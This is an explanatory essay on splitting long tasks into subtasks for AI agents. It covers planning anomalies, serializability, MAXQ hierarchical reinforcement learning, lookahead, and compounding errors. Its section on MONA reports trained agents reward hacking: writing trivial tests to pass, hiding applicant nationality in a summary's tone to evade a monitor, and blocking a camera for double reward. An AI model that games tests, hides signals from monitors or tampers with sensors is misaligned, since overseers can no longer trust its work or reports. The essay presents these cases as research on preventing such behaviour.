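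Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, used the violations to work out what to change. It gave each subgoal a holding period, the stretch of the plan over which the subgoal must stay true once achieved. When a step for one subgoal made another false during its holding period, INTERPLAN first swapped the order of the two subgoals. If they still conflicted, it moved the precondition that had caused the conflict, here "nothing on top of A", ahead of the subgoal it had undone. That gave the three-move plan in about two seconds of computing time.

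### What a bad split costs

The wasted moves may not matter. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, remarks that the anomaly would not matter to anyone who did not care how good the plan was, since the five-move plan does build the tower. Every move in the blocks world can be reversed, so a bad order only wastes time.

In other conflicts, achieving one subgoal can make another permanently impossible. In a doctoral thesis, Tate (1975) gives the typical example of swapping the values of two computer registers. Suppose X holds 1 and Y holds 2. Copying Y into X achieves the first subgoal but erases the only 1, so the program can no longer put a 1 into Y. It has to save the 1 somewhere else before copying. The billing migration has the same kind of conflict, because closing the old system deletes the only copies of the attachments.

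Doing one subtask can also make another easier, which Nau calls an enabling-condition interaction. Splitting the subtasks can lose this benefit. In Nau's example, John lives two miles from both a bakery and a dairy, which are one mile apart. If he buys bread and milk on one trip, he travels five miles. Two subagents sent separately from his house would travel a total of eight miles. Both would pass their tests, and neither could know that three of those miles were unnecessary.

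Taking advantage of these interactions is hard. Nau reports that for some restricted classes of planning problem, a planner can quickly find a plan by handling each subgoal separately, but finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of other hard problems. Perez and Veloso (1993) add that some interactions that affect a plan's quality don't appear in the preconditions and effects of its actions. For example, if a plane and a package both have to reach Boston, flying the plane there first means it has to come back for the package. A check for conflicts wouldn't flag that plan, because every action is legal and each subgoal is achievable.

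### Choosing different subgoals

Korf argues that the conflict in the Sussman anomaly comes from the subgoals, not the blocks. If the planner adds a third subgoal, "C on the table", and puts it first, the robot can move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, without undoing anything. This works for any stack, because a robot that builds from the bottom up never needs to disturb a block it has placed.

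Korf also criticises most earlier planners because they could only rearrange the actions that each subgoal needed on its own, and could not add new ones to resolve the conflict. In the billing migration, the missing step that copies the attachments is such an action, since neither the import nor the switch-off needs it on its own.

A conflict between subtasks sometimes means that a subtask is missing, but it is hard to know which one. The request for the tower does not mention the table, and the firm's request did not mention documents, so a model that splits a request by its wording would probably miss both. Search can find some of these orders automatically. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner) shows that many standard planning problems are easy when the goal is a single condition, and it uses one simple search procedure to order joint goals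 and solve the resulting pieces. However, such a search needs a complete model of what each action does.

### Choosing a different planner

Korf's definition of serializability concerns the states a problem can be in. In the 1990s Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld extended it by showing that serializability also depends on the planner. They call subgoals trivially serializable for a planner if it can take them up in any order and always extend its plan to cover the next one. Subgoals are laboriously serializable if only some orders work, so the planner may have to backtrack to find one. Kambhampati, Ihrig and Srivastava later argued in *A Candidate Set based analysis of Subgoal Interactions in conjunctive goal planning* (1996) that all existing accounts of serializability, including Korf's, differ only in the kind of unfinished plan they assume.

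In the blocks example, a planner that starts with "A on B" might plan "C to the table, then A onto B". If it can only add steps at the end, it can't then move B onto C, because A is already on top of B. A partial-order planner that starts with the same subgoal records only that C must move at some point before A does, so it can later insert "B onto C" between the two moves. The subgoals therefore conflict only for the planner that has to add steps at the end.

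To find where a new step can go, a partial-order planner keeps a list of causal links. A causal link names a step that makes a condition true (the producer), the condition q, and a later step that relies on it (the consumer):

producer —q→ consumer

A step threatens the link if it makes q false and the current ordering allows it to fall between the producer and the consumer. The planner can remove the threat by putting the step before the producer or after the consumer. If it can do neither, it has to change something else in the plan, for example by finding another way to make q true.

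In the anomaly, "B onto C" requires B's top to be clear, which it is at the start. "A onto B" would cover B, so the planner puts it after "B onto C". "C to the table" requires C's top to be clear, and "B onto C" would cover C, so the planner puts "B onto C" after "C to the table". These two decisions fix the order of all three moves, and the result is the best plan.

Minton, Bresina and Drummond, in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, give an exact test for when the order of two steps matters. Two steps interact if the plan has not yet fixed their order and either

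- one step adds or deletes a condition that the other needs, or
- one step adds a condition that the other deletes.

"Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning: A Comparative Analysis" examines a partial-order planner, which orders only the steps that interact. Ten steps with no interactions can run in 3,628,800 different orders, and one partial plan covers them all. The paper proves that this planner never has more plans to search than a matching planner that fixes every order, and may have exponentially fewer. Whether this saves time depends on how the planner searches. In one test domain, it saved time with depth-first search, which follows one line of choices as far as it goes before trying another, but not with a strategy that sampled plans repeatedly.

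An orchestrator could use the same test to decide which subtasks it can safely hand out at once. But a planner can insert a step into a gap only before execution begins. An agent that plans as it goes may already have put A onto B by the time it considers B and C, and then it has to undo that move.

The other limit is that a causal link protects a condition only if a step or goal in the plan depends on it, and the migration's plan leaves out the clerks who will open the contracts. Suppose the firm adds the goal "contracts still open after the old system has closed". The planner then records a link from the files in the old storage to that goal, and deleting the storage threatens the link. Reordering the steps can't remove the threat, because the files are there from the start and the goal has to hold at the end. The planner has to meet the goal another way, such as by adding a step that copies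 the files to the new system.

### Counting finished parts of a Rubik's Cube

Better subgoals or a better planner can remove the conflict from the Sussman anomaly, but neither has done so for Rubik's Cube. Korf noted that all the published solutions displace pieces already in place, at least temporarily, to place the others.

One might still hope that the number of pieces in place shows how close the cube is to a solution, even if the number sometimes has to drop. Korf tested this on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has eight pieces and 3,674,160 possible states. That is few enough for a computer to visit every state and record the smallest number of moves that solves it. No state is more than 11 moves from the solution, and the average is 8.76. Korf then took four plausible measures of progress and calculated, for every score a measure could give, the average true distance of the states with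 that score:

- the number of pieces in the correct position and orientation;
- one point for each piece in the correct position and one for each in the correct orientation;
- the number of neighbouring pairs that are correct relative to each other;
- the number of moves each piece would need on its own, added up over all the pieces.

None of the measures was useful, because no score on any of them identified states even one move closer to the solution than average. For almost every score, the average distance was within 10% of 8.76 moves. The only notable exceptions were states that scored close to a solved cube, and these were further from the solution than average.

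With the faulty safe, by contrast, the count is an excellent measure, because each dial that has clicked removes about 50 tries from the remaining work. A count of finished parts is therefore informative to the extent that those parts stay finished while the agent completes the others. The cube is an extreme case that Korf chose for its difficulty, and most office or software tasks probably fall between it and the safe. But the count doesn't show where a task falls in that range. In the migration, three of the four subtasks had passed when the only copies of the attachments were one step away from deletion.

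This matters whenever developers reward an agent for finishing parts of a task, as Moonshot did early in Kimi K2.5's training and Google DeepMind did with milestones on web tasks. They are assuming that each milestone brings the agent closer to its goal. That is reasonable when milestones stay reached, which may well be true when an agent fills in a form page by page. But on a task like the cube, the reward would teach the agent nothing useful.

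Korf's own solution was to treat a fixed sequence of moves, called a macro, as a single step. A macro may break earlier subgoals along the way, but by the end it restores them all and achieves one more. Korf's program stores the macros in a table with one column per subgoal, and solves the cube by applying one macro from each column in turn. The table is small because the number of macros is the sum of the column sizes, while the number of states is their product. Splitting the cube this way adds moves, but the solution is never longer than the shortest one multiplied by the number of subgoals.

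Ordinary work has macros too. When an agent renames a function used in fifty files, its first edit breaks the program, which stays broken until the last edit. If the harness stopped the agent whenever a previously passing test failed, the agent could never finish the rename. The tests need to run at the end of the macro, so a subtask boundary should not fall in the middle of one.

Korf acknowledges that every solvable task technically has serializable subgoals, because the agent could repeatedly adopt the subgoal "one move closer to the solution". But the only known ways to check whether a move has met that subgoal are to search the whole space or keep a table of every state. Likewise, there may be a perfect way to split a long task, but it is useful only if an agent can check whether each subgoal has been met.

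### Parts that are almost independent

So far, one part either disturbs another or does not. In many real systems every part affects every other, but only slightly. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. Such systems have two properties:

1. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
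2. In the long run, each part depends on the others, but only in an aggregate way.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

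Some invented rates show how far apart the two timescales can be. Take two rooms of two cubicles each, where every cubicle borders one cubicle in the other room. Let heat flow between cubicles in the same room at a rate of r = 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and through the wall between the rooms at ε = 0.01 per hour. The remaining differences after t hours are then approximately

difference within a room ≈ e^(−2rt) of its starting value

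difference between the rooms ≈ e^(−2εt) of its starting value

After three hours, the difference within a room has fallen to about 0.25% of its starting value, while the difference between the rooms is still at 94%. Someone who measured for only those three hours would reasonably conclude that the rooms did not affect each other. But after ten days, the difference between the rooms is below 1%.

A subtask's success test usually runs when the subtask ends, and at that point the subtasks may look independent. Treating them as independent may be accurate enough for a job that takes an hour, but over several weeks the effects of weak connections between them can add up. For example, four subagents that share a server might each leave a few temporary files behind, which cause no trouble until the disk fills up on the ninth day. Tests of short runs are therefore weak evidence about long ones, even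 if the agent and its subtasks stay the same.

The second, more encouraging property is that once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the whole building's temperature will change, without readings from the separate cubicles. If a long task is nearly decomposable, an orchestrator does not need to follow everything its subagents do. A few totals, such as money spent or disk space used, may be enough. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting subagents return short summaries.

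Near decomposability applies only where the connections between parts are weak. Deleting the old storage affects the imported records all at once, and nobody could have predicted this from the totals the import reported. Simon notes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, although they are common in nature and in organisations, where people mostly deal with colleagues in their own department. He treats an economy as largely nearly decomposable, with the exception of consumers, who are closely connected to almost every industry. A shared database or settings file can have the same role in software, and a decomposition that treats it as just another part will underestimate how much the other parts depend on it.

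### Consistent parts that make an inconsistent whole

Subtasks that only produce information can also conflict, even though none undoes another's work. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) proves when this can happen for agents that estimate probabilities.

Suppose one subagent gives the Republican a 0.6 probability of winning an election, and another gives the Democrat 0.6. Each number is a valid probability on its own, but if only one of the two can win, they can't both be right, because they add up to 1.2. An agent that acted on both would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the Republican wins, and pay another 60 cents for the matching ticket on the Democrat. It would spend $1.20 and get back at most a dollar.

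Kotawala's theorem covers systems in which each question belongs to one component and the final answer simply collects the components' numbers. Let M_local be the set of all combinations of answers that are consistent within each component, and M_joint the set that also satisfies every constraint linking the components. Then

consistent components always give a consistent whole ⇔ M_joint = M_local

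The guarantee holds only if the linking constraints rule out nothing that the components would allow on their own. If so, any combination of answers that are consistent within their components is acceptable. Otherwise, some combination is consistent within each component but breaks a linking constraint, and the system will produce it whenever each component gives its part of that combination.

The size of the inconsistency is the distance from the collected answers to the nearest combination in M_joint. For the election, if one of the two candidates must win, the nearest combination is (0.5, 0.5) and the distance is

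√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

In one of Kotawala's tests, four models were each given a different sector and estimated the chance that the largest American AI start-up to go public in 2026 would come from it. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no model had this information. Their estimates added up to 2.50.

The theorem shows only that inconsistent combinations exist, not how often they occur or how large the inconsistencies are. Kotawala measured both, mostly in a simulation that assigned related questions to different models at random. When the questions covered all the outcomes of an event, the answers were inconsistent in 94% of cases. A panel that included stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave inconsistent answers slightly more often (98%), but the average inconsistency was smaller (0.072 against 0.118). On 20 hard cases, showing each model the constraint and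 the other models' answers reduced the average inconsistency from 0.52 to 0.30 but did not eliminate it in any case.

Other designs avoid the problem by using more model calls. If every model answers every question consistently, the average of their answers is also consistent, but the system has to ask each question many times. A planner built on a strong reasoning model, which could question the specialists repeatedly before submitting its answers, had no inconsistencies in 200 trials but needed nearly seven times as many calls. The fastest fix is to move the collected answers to the nearest consistent combination, which takes about a millisecond. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. This correction would change the two election estimates to 0.5 each even if the Republican was almost certain to win.

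That correction also requires someone to write down the constraints first. Kotawala's method does not infer constraints that are only implicit in the agents' messages to each other. It would catch the two election forecasts because anyone can state that only one candidate wins. In the billing migration, nobody had stated the corresponding constraint, that the links must point to storage that will still exist after the switch-off.

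## What a finished subtask is worth to the rest of the task

The quick export in the billing migration did harm by leaving out the payment history. No later step damaged the export, unlike in cases where one subtask undoes another. To compare the quick export with the slower format, the firm has to put a number on end-state value, and reinforcement learning offers a way to do that.

### Reward and value

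In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after each step, which is negative if the step costs something. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …]

The E stands for the average over random outcomes. Many versions also discount later rewards, so that they count for less. End-state value is V(s), where s is the state in which a subtask stops.

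Suppose the quick export takes one hour and the slow one takes three, and count every hour of anyone's work as −1. The quick export leaves out the payment history, so a clerk spends an extra ten minutes on each of 60 refunds over the next year, or ten hours in all. With the history, refunds take no extra work. The quick export therefore has a reward of −1 and an end-state value of −10, for a total of −11. The slow one has a reward of −3 and an end-state value of 0, for a total of −3. An agent that counts only its own hours would choose the quick export, because it saves the agent two hours, even though it gives the clerk ten hours of extra work.

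### The value of a subtask and the value of what comes after

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, made this addition into a general method. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and a learning program works out how to carry out each one. If the agent is working on a parent task i, is in state s, and starts subtask a, the value of that choice is

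Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while it carries out the subtask. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward it expects afterwards while it finishes the parent task. Without discounting, C is an average over the states s′ in which the subtask might end:

C(i, s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(i, s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the subtask ends in s′, and V(i, s′) is the end-state value of s′.

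Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It has to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. The taxi loses 1 point for each action, earns 20 for a delivery, and loses another 10 for trying to pick up or put down a passenger in the wrong place. The task has two main subtasks, "get the passenger" and "deliver the passenger", and both use a smaller one, "drive to a given place".

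Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger, whose destination is seven squares from the pickup point. Getting the passenger takes one move and one pickup, so V is −2. The delivery takes seven moves and one putdown and earns 20, so C is 20 − 8 = 12. The value of starting with "get the passenger" is therefore −2 + 12 = 10. The same formula applies within that subtask, where driving to the passenger has a V of −1 and the remaining pickup gives a C of −1.

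Dietterich proves that these sums give the exact value of any policy that fits the hierarchy. The trouble arises because the agent usually considers V and ignores C when it chooses actions inside a subtask.

### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more reward on the whole task. Such a policy can still earn less than the best possible policy, because the programmer's hierarchy may rule that one out.

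A policy is recursively optimal if it carries out each subtask in the best way for that subtask's own reward, given how it carries out the smaller subtasks within it. When choosing which subtask to start, the agent still takes into account C, the reward it expects from completing the parent task after that subtask ends. But while carrying out the subtask, it ignores everything that happens afterward.

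Recursive optimality is the weaker standard, and Dietterich chose it because the program can then solve each subtask without considering its context. The program learns only once how to drive the taxi to a given place, and uses the same skill whether or not a passenger is on board. While fetching a passenger, it can ignore the passenger's destination.

The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, so a program that learns it without a hierarchy must store 3,000 values. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich shows that a hierarchy alone raises this to 14,000, because the program stores values for every subtask in every state. If each subtask ignores information irrelevant to it, the program needs only 632 values. In the experiments, the program with a hierarchy learned much faster than the one without a hierarchy when its subtasks ignored irrelevant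 information, but more slowly when they didn't.

Designers give subagents short, separate contexts for much the same reason. A subagent that exports records can do its job without reading about European data rules or the supplier's closure procedure, and the designer can reuse it in another migration. But it cannot find out that the firm will need the payment history.

Recursive optimality does not make the overall result worse when a subtask can end in only one state. "Get the passenger" always ends with the passenger in the taxi at the pickup point, so every successful way of doing it leaves the same work. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had missed the problem because they studied subtasks of this kind. But many different files can pass the test "the file holds 40,000 records", and some are worth much more to the firm than others. Many different programs can also pass the same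 tests, including some that are hard to maintain.

### A room with two doors

In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Each move earns a reward of −1. The programmer defines two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal". Two doors connect the rooms, and going through either one completes the first subtask. The best route to the goal takes two more moves from the upper door and six from the lower, so those end states have values of −2 and −6.

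Suppose the robot is one move from the lower door and four from the upper.

| Door | Reward for leaving the room | End-state value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| Upper | −4 | −2 | −6 |

The robot should walk to the upper door. But if its subtask is only to leave the room, it uses the lower door, because leaving that way takes one move instead of four. It then takes the shortest route from there to the goal. It has done both subtasks as well as possible, but its whole route is one move longer than necessary. The parent task can't correct this, because it can only start "leave the room" and then "go to the goal".

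The loss is small here because the robot can never lose more than the difference between the doors, which is only four moves. In the migration, the end states differ by ten hours of a clerk's time. They could differ by far more if the firm were legally required to keep the missing records, because it cannot export them again after the old system closes.

The programmer can fix this by adding the end-state values to the subtask's reward. MAXQ allows this through a pseudo-reward, a number the program adds during learning based on the state in which the subtask ends. If the programmer sets it to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, the robot compares a total of −6 for the upper door with −7 for the lower and takes the upper door. With the right pseudo-rewards, the recursively optimal policy is also the best policy overall, provided the robot can use every basic action within each subtask.

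But the −2 and −6 are the lengths of the best routes through the right-hand room, so the programmer has to solve the second subtask before the robot starts the first. In a task with 20 subtasks, the right pseudo-reward for the first depends on how the agent will do the other 19. Dean and Lin, whose method Dietterich describes, start from guesses, solve all the subtasks, use the solution to correct the guesses, and repeat. This eventually produces a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly can take as long as solving the whole task undivided.

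Dietterich gave every successful end state a pseudo-reward of 0 and every unsuccessful one a large penalty, such as −100. This worked well on the problems in the paper. An orchestrator in effect does the same when it gives a subagent a pass/fail test, because all the ways of passing count as equally good.

A rough estimate is often enough, though. From its starting point, the robot will choose correctly as long as the pseudo-reward for the upper door exceeds the one for the lower door by more than three moves. Similarly, an orchestrator doesn't need to predict the clerk's hours. It could tell the exporting subagent to "prefer a format that keeps past payments, because the finance team uses them for refunds", which would probably outweigh two hours of extra work. The orchestrator would have to know about the refunds, but not solve the rest of the task.

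The designer can also replace the subtask with two, "leave by the upper door" and "leave by the lower door". Each has a single end state, and the parent can use C to choose between them. This works when the end states differ in only a few important ways and the designer knows what they are.

A subtask's end states also have to fit the next subtask's stopping condition. Dietterich describes a version in which the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is nearer than the goal from most places in that room, so the robot goes back to the left-hand room. It then moves between the two rooms forever, completing a subtask each time it leaves one.

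### Choosing one step at a time

A language-model agent faces the same problem at every step if it picks the action that looks best at the moment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to this. They model the agent as giving each available action a score and taking the one with the highest score. They then prove several results about settings in which every action has a fixed, known outcome:

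1. Whenever the score ranks action a above action b, there is some environment in which a leads to no reward at all and b leads to a reward as large as one likes. The agent chooses a and gets nothing.
2. Beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of actions at once, does not remove the problem. If it keeps B sequences, then B + 1 attractive but worthless first moves are enough to push out the good one.
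3. In the same environments, an agent that adds up the rewards of the next two moves finds the best choice.
4. Looking ahead a fixed distance only moves the problem. If the agent counts the rewards of the next k moves in a task of H moves, there are environments where it loses at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest reward for a single move and the brackets mean rounding down. With 101 moves and a lookahead of four, the agent can miss 20 of these rewards. The proof places each reward one move beyond the point where the agent stops looking.

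These are worst cases, and they depend on what the score contains. The proofs make no assumption about whether the score reflects later rewards, so they can use environments where it is misleading. If the score included the correct end-state value, as in the repaired version of the two-door room, the agent could choose one step at a time and still do as well as possible. A language model's judgment of which steps look good probably includes some of this value, because the model has learned from many accounts of how similar work turned out. Experiments are needed to find out how much it includes.

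Wang and colleagues tested it on questions that an agent answers by moving through a graph of facts, one link at a time. They ensured that each graph contained a route to the answer. They also identified traps, first moves that score well but leave the answer much further away or out of reach. They compared four ways of choosing moves: taking the best-looking single step, beam search with eight sequences, a lookahead of two moves, and their own method, FLARE. Before each move, FLARE simulates 16 sequences of up to three moves and has a language model rate each sequence as a whole. It credits each rating to the sequence's first move, takes the best first move, and plans again from the new position.

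| Method | Average step at which the agent first went wrong | Runs that began with a trap | Runs that still reached the answer after going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.6 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The differences in accuracy disappeared when every method had to begin with a good move, and every method failed when it had to begin with a trap. Averaged over three sets of questions, four models and two agent designs, accuracy was 71.5% for single steps, 74.7% for beam search, 77.6% for lookahead and 83.2% for FLARE. Beam search chose more traps than the single-step method but still answered slightly more questions correctly, so the trap rate does not fully explain accuracy. Better planning could also make up for a weaker model. LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o choosing single steps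 in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth.

On ALFWorld's household chores, the ReAct agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE's explicit search at each move. This suggests that training can supply in advance much of the foresight that search provides, although Wang and colleagues conclude that coherent long tasks require explicit planning while the agent works. Current agents trained on final results, such as Kimi K2.5, are probably closer to that trained agent than to the 2024 models in the main experiments.

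Lookahead also requires a way to simulate what an action will do, which is easy on a graph of known facts. An agent migrating customers could run a similar simulation by copying both systems, switching off the copy of the old one, and trying to open the contracts. That would expose the broken links to the attachments, but the agent would find the missing payment history only if it also thought to try a refund, which in the real migration came three weeks after the last step.

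### Adding later success to the reward for a subgoal

Developers can also include the value of the end state in the reward for each subgoal during training, much as Dietterich's pseudo-rewards do. The milestone rewards that Google DeepMind used for web tasks don't capture this value by themselves, because an agent earns the same reward however it reaches a milestone.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hi-Agent*, set out to go further with an agent that operates a phone. One model looks at the screen and writes the next subgoal, such as "click on the Chrome icon", and another turns it into a tap at a particular point. The paper takes the formula V + C from MAXQ as its motivation: a good subgoal should be one that the second model can carry out now and should also help the task succeed later. The reward for a subgoal is

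r = 0.4 · r_format + 0.3 · r_env + 0.3 · V_judge

The first term checks that the subgoal is in the required format. The second is 1 if the resulting tap matches the one in a reference solution. The third comes from a much larger model, which is supposed to estimate whether the subgoal will contribute to long-term success.

However, the larger model's instructions don't include that. They tell it to check whether the subgoal is a single action, whether it follows from the current screen, whether the keyboard is open if the agent has to type, and whether the button it needs is there. One worked example gives full marks for pressing the back button on a page of search results, with the comment that this is "valid but unrelated to task". The score therefore measures whether a step is possible, which is closer to V than to C. Most of the foresight in this reward probably comes from the reference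 solutions, since the system that produced them completed 93.2% of a set of test tasks.

The agent completed 87.9% of general phone tasks, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier method, and 68.8% of shopping tasks, compared with 67.2%. When the researchers changed the screen on which each task began, it still completed 83.2% of the general tasks, while the earlier method fell to 27.6%. The researchers also tested the agent without the hierarchy or without the training. These tests show that both matter, but they can't show how much the judge's score added.

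Wu and colleagues also claim to prove that a recursively optimal policy is the best policy overall whenever the best sequence of actions divides into valid subtasks. The two-door room is a counterexample. The best route there divides into leaving the room and going to the goal, but the recursively optimal robot leaves by the wrong door. The proof compares different choices of subtask but doesn't account for different ways of finishing the same one. This may do little harm in their own system, where a subgoal is usually a single tap and has only one successful end state, but it would matter for an agent whose subtasks take an hour each.

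### The case for optimizing one step at a time

All these methods try to let later results influence earlier choices. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that this can be dangerous when the later rewards are imperfect. An agent that learns from the total reward over many steps may discover that an early step can make a later reward easier to get. *MONA* uses the term "multi-step reward hacking" for cases where the agent gets a high reward through a strategy its designers would not want, and that strategy needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

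Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, stops rewards from flowing backwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) comes from the rewards the agent actually goes on to collect. MONA instead maximizes

r(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

where the approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, which can be a person or another model, has to make this prediction without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but it learns only those steps of the plan that the overseer thinks are good ones.

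Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best policy, an agent that chooses one step at a time also follows the best policy. This is the same fix as writing the correct values on the two doors, except that the overseer supplies them. They also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and may do better because it can choose better individual steps.

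The first experiment had Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA had the same rewards to learn from. It earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

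In the second experiment, the agent first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to signal the nationality through the summary's tone. It praised the low ratio of debt to income of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little money left over. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this agent's score. It had almost no effect on the score of the agent trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

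The monitor's reward mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. The difference between the two agents in this experiment seems to come much more from cutting the link between the steps than from the approval.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent that optimized over many steps blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in for a double reward. With MONA and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to complete the task at all, but with too many steps it blocked the camera again. Even with a lot of noise, optimizing over some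 intermediate numbers of steps gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. MONA also leads to lower measured reward, almost by definition, because ordinary training maximizes that number and MONA doesn't. For these reasons, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for later ones whose strategies people might not understand. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answer to each test.

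Letting the overseer see outcomes does not solve this. In one variant, a fixed copy of the model finished each loan decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Whether later results should shape earlier steps therefore depends on how far the designers trust the final score. Suppose the firm trains its migration agent to reduce customer complaints in the following month. Ordinary training reinforces whatever improves that score, so if refund problems cause complaints, it could teach the agent to choose the slow export, even if nobody at the firm had thought of refunds. It could equally teach the agent to import customers with a setting that hides the complaint form. MONA includes only the consequences that the overseer can foresee. An overseer would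 probably reject hiding the form, but one who had never thought of refunds would also have no reason to prefer the slow export.

The designers also have to decide how much work counts as one step. If the whole migration is one step, MONA makes no difference, because the agent can do everything that worries them within that step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

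## How small the subtasks can be

Smaller steps are easier to check, but the task then has more steps, and the agent can fail at any of them.

### The chance that every step succeeds

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. If the task needs every step, then

P(all n steps right) = p^n

If the agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.98, it finishes 82% of 10-step tasks but only 36% of 50-step tasks. To finish 82% of the 50-step tasks, it would have to cut its error rate per step from 2% to 0.4%.

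Splitting a task helps only if the smaller parts make the agent more accurate or make its errors easier to find and fix. If an agent has an 82% chance of finishing a ten-minute job, dividing the job into ten one-minute jobs with a 98% chance each leaves the overall chance at about 82%.

Real errors aren't independent. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models tracking a changing state made an error on 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed a wrong one. The chance of getting every step right is therefore the product of each step's chance of success when all earlier steps were right. The average success rate over all steps is a little too low for this calculation because it includes steps taken after an error.

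The formula also treats every error as fatal. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective p rises from 0.98 to 0.99, and it finishes 61% of 50-step tasks instead of 36%. Agents differ widely in how well they recover. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) examined financial-modelling tasks in which an agent hit at least one error. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed an error in 50% of them and got the whole task right in 45%. MiniMax M2.5 fixed an error in 47% but got only 9% right, because the rest of its work was usually too far off. *MASIF* (2026) studied teams of agents and found that the agent that made a local error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. But an agent can repair only the errors it detects, so repair does little about the consequences that the subtasks leave out.

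### Whether agents have a half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's measurements in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord's hypothesis was that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, then

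P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon, which now works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about a quarter. The 99% horizon should be only a seventieth. Ord took the rough fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

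In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the timescale and κ sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. The fitted κ was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, which suggested that both become less likely to fail the further they get.

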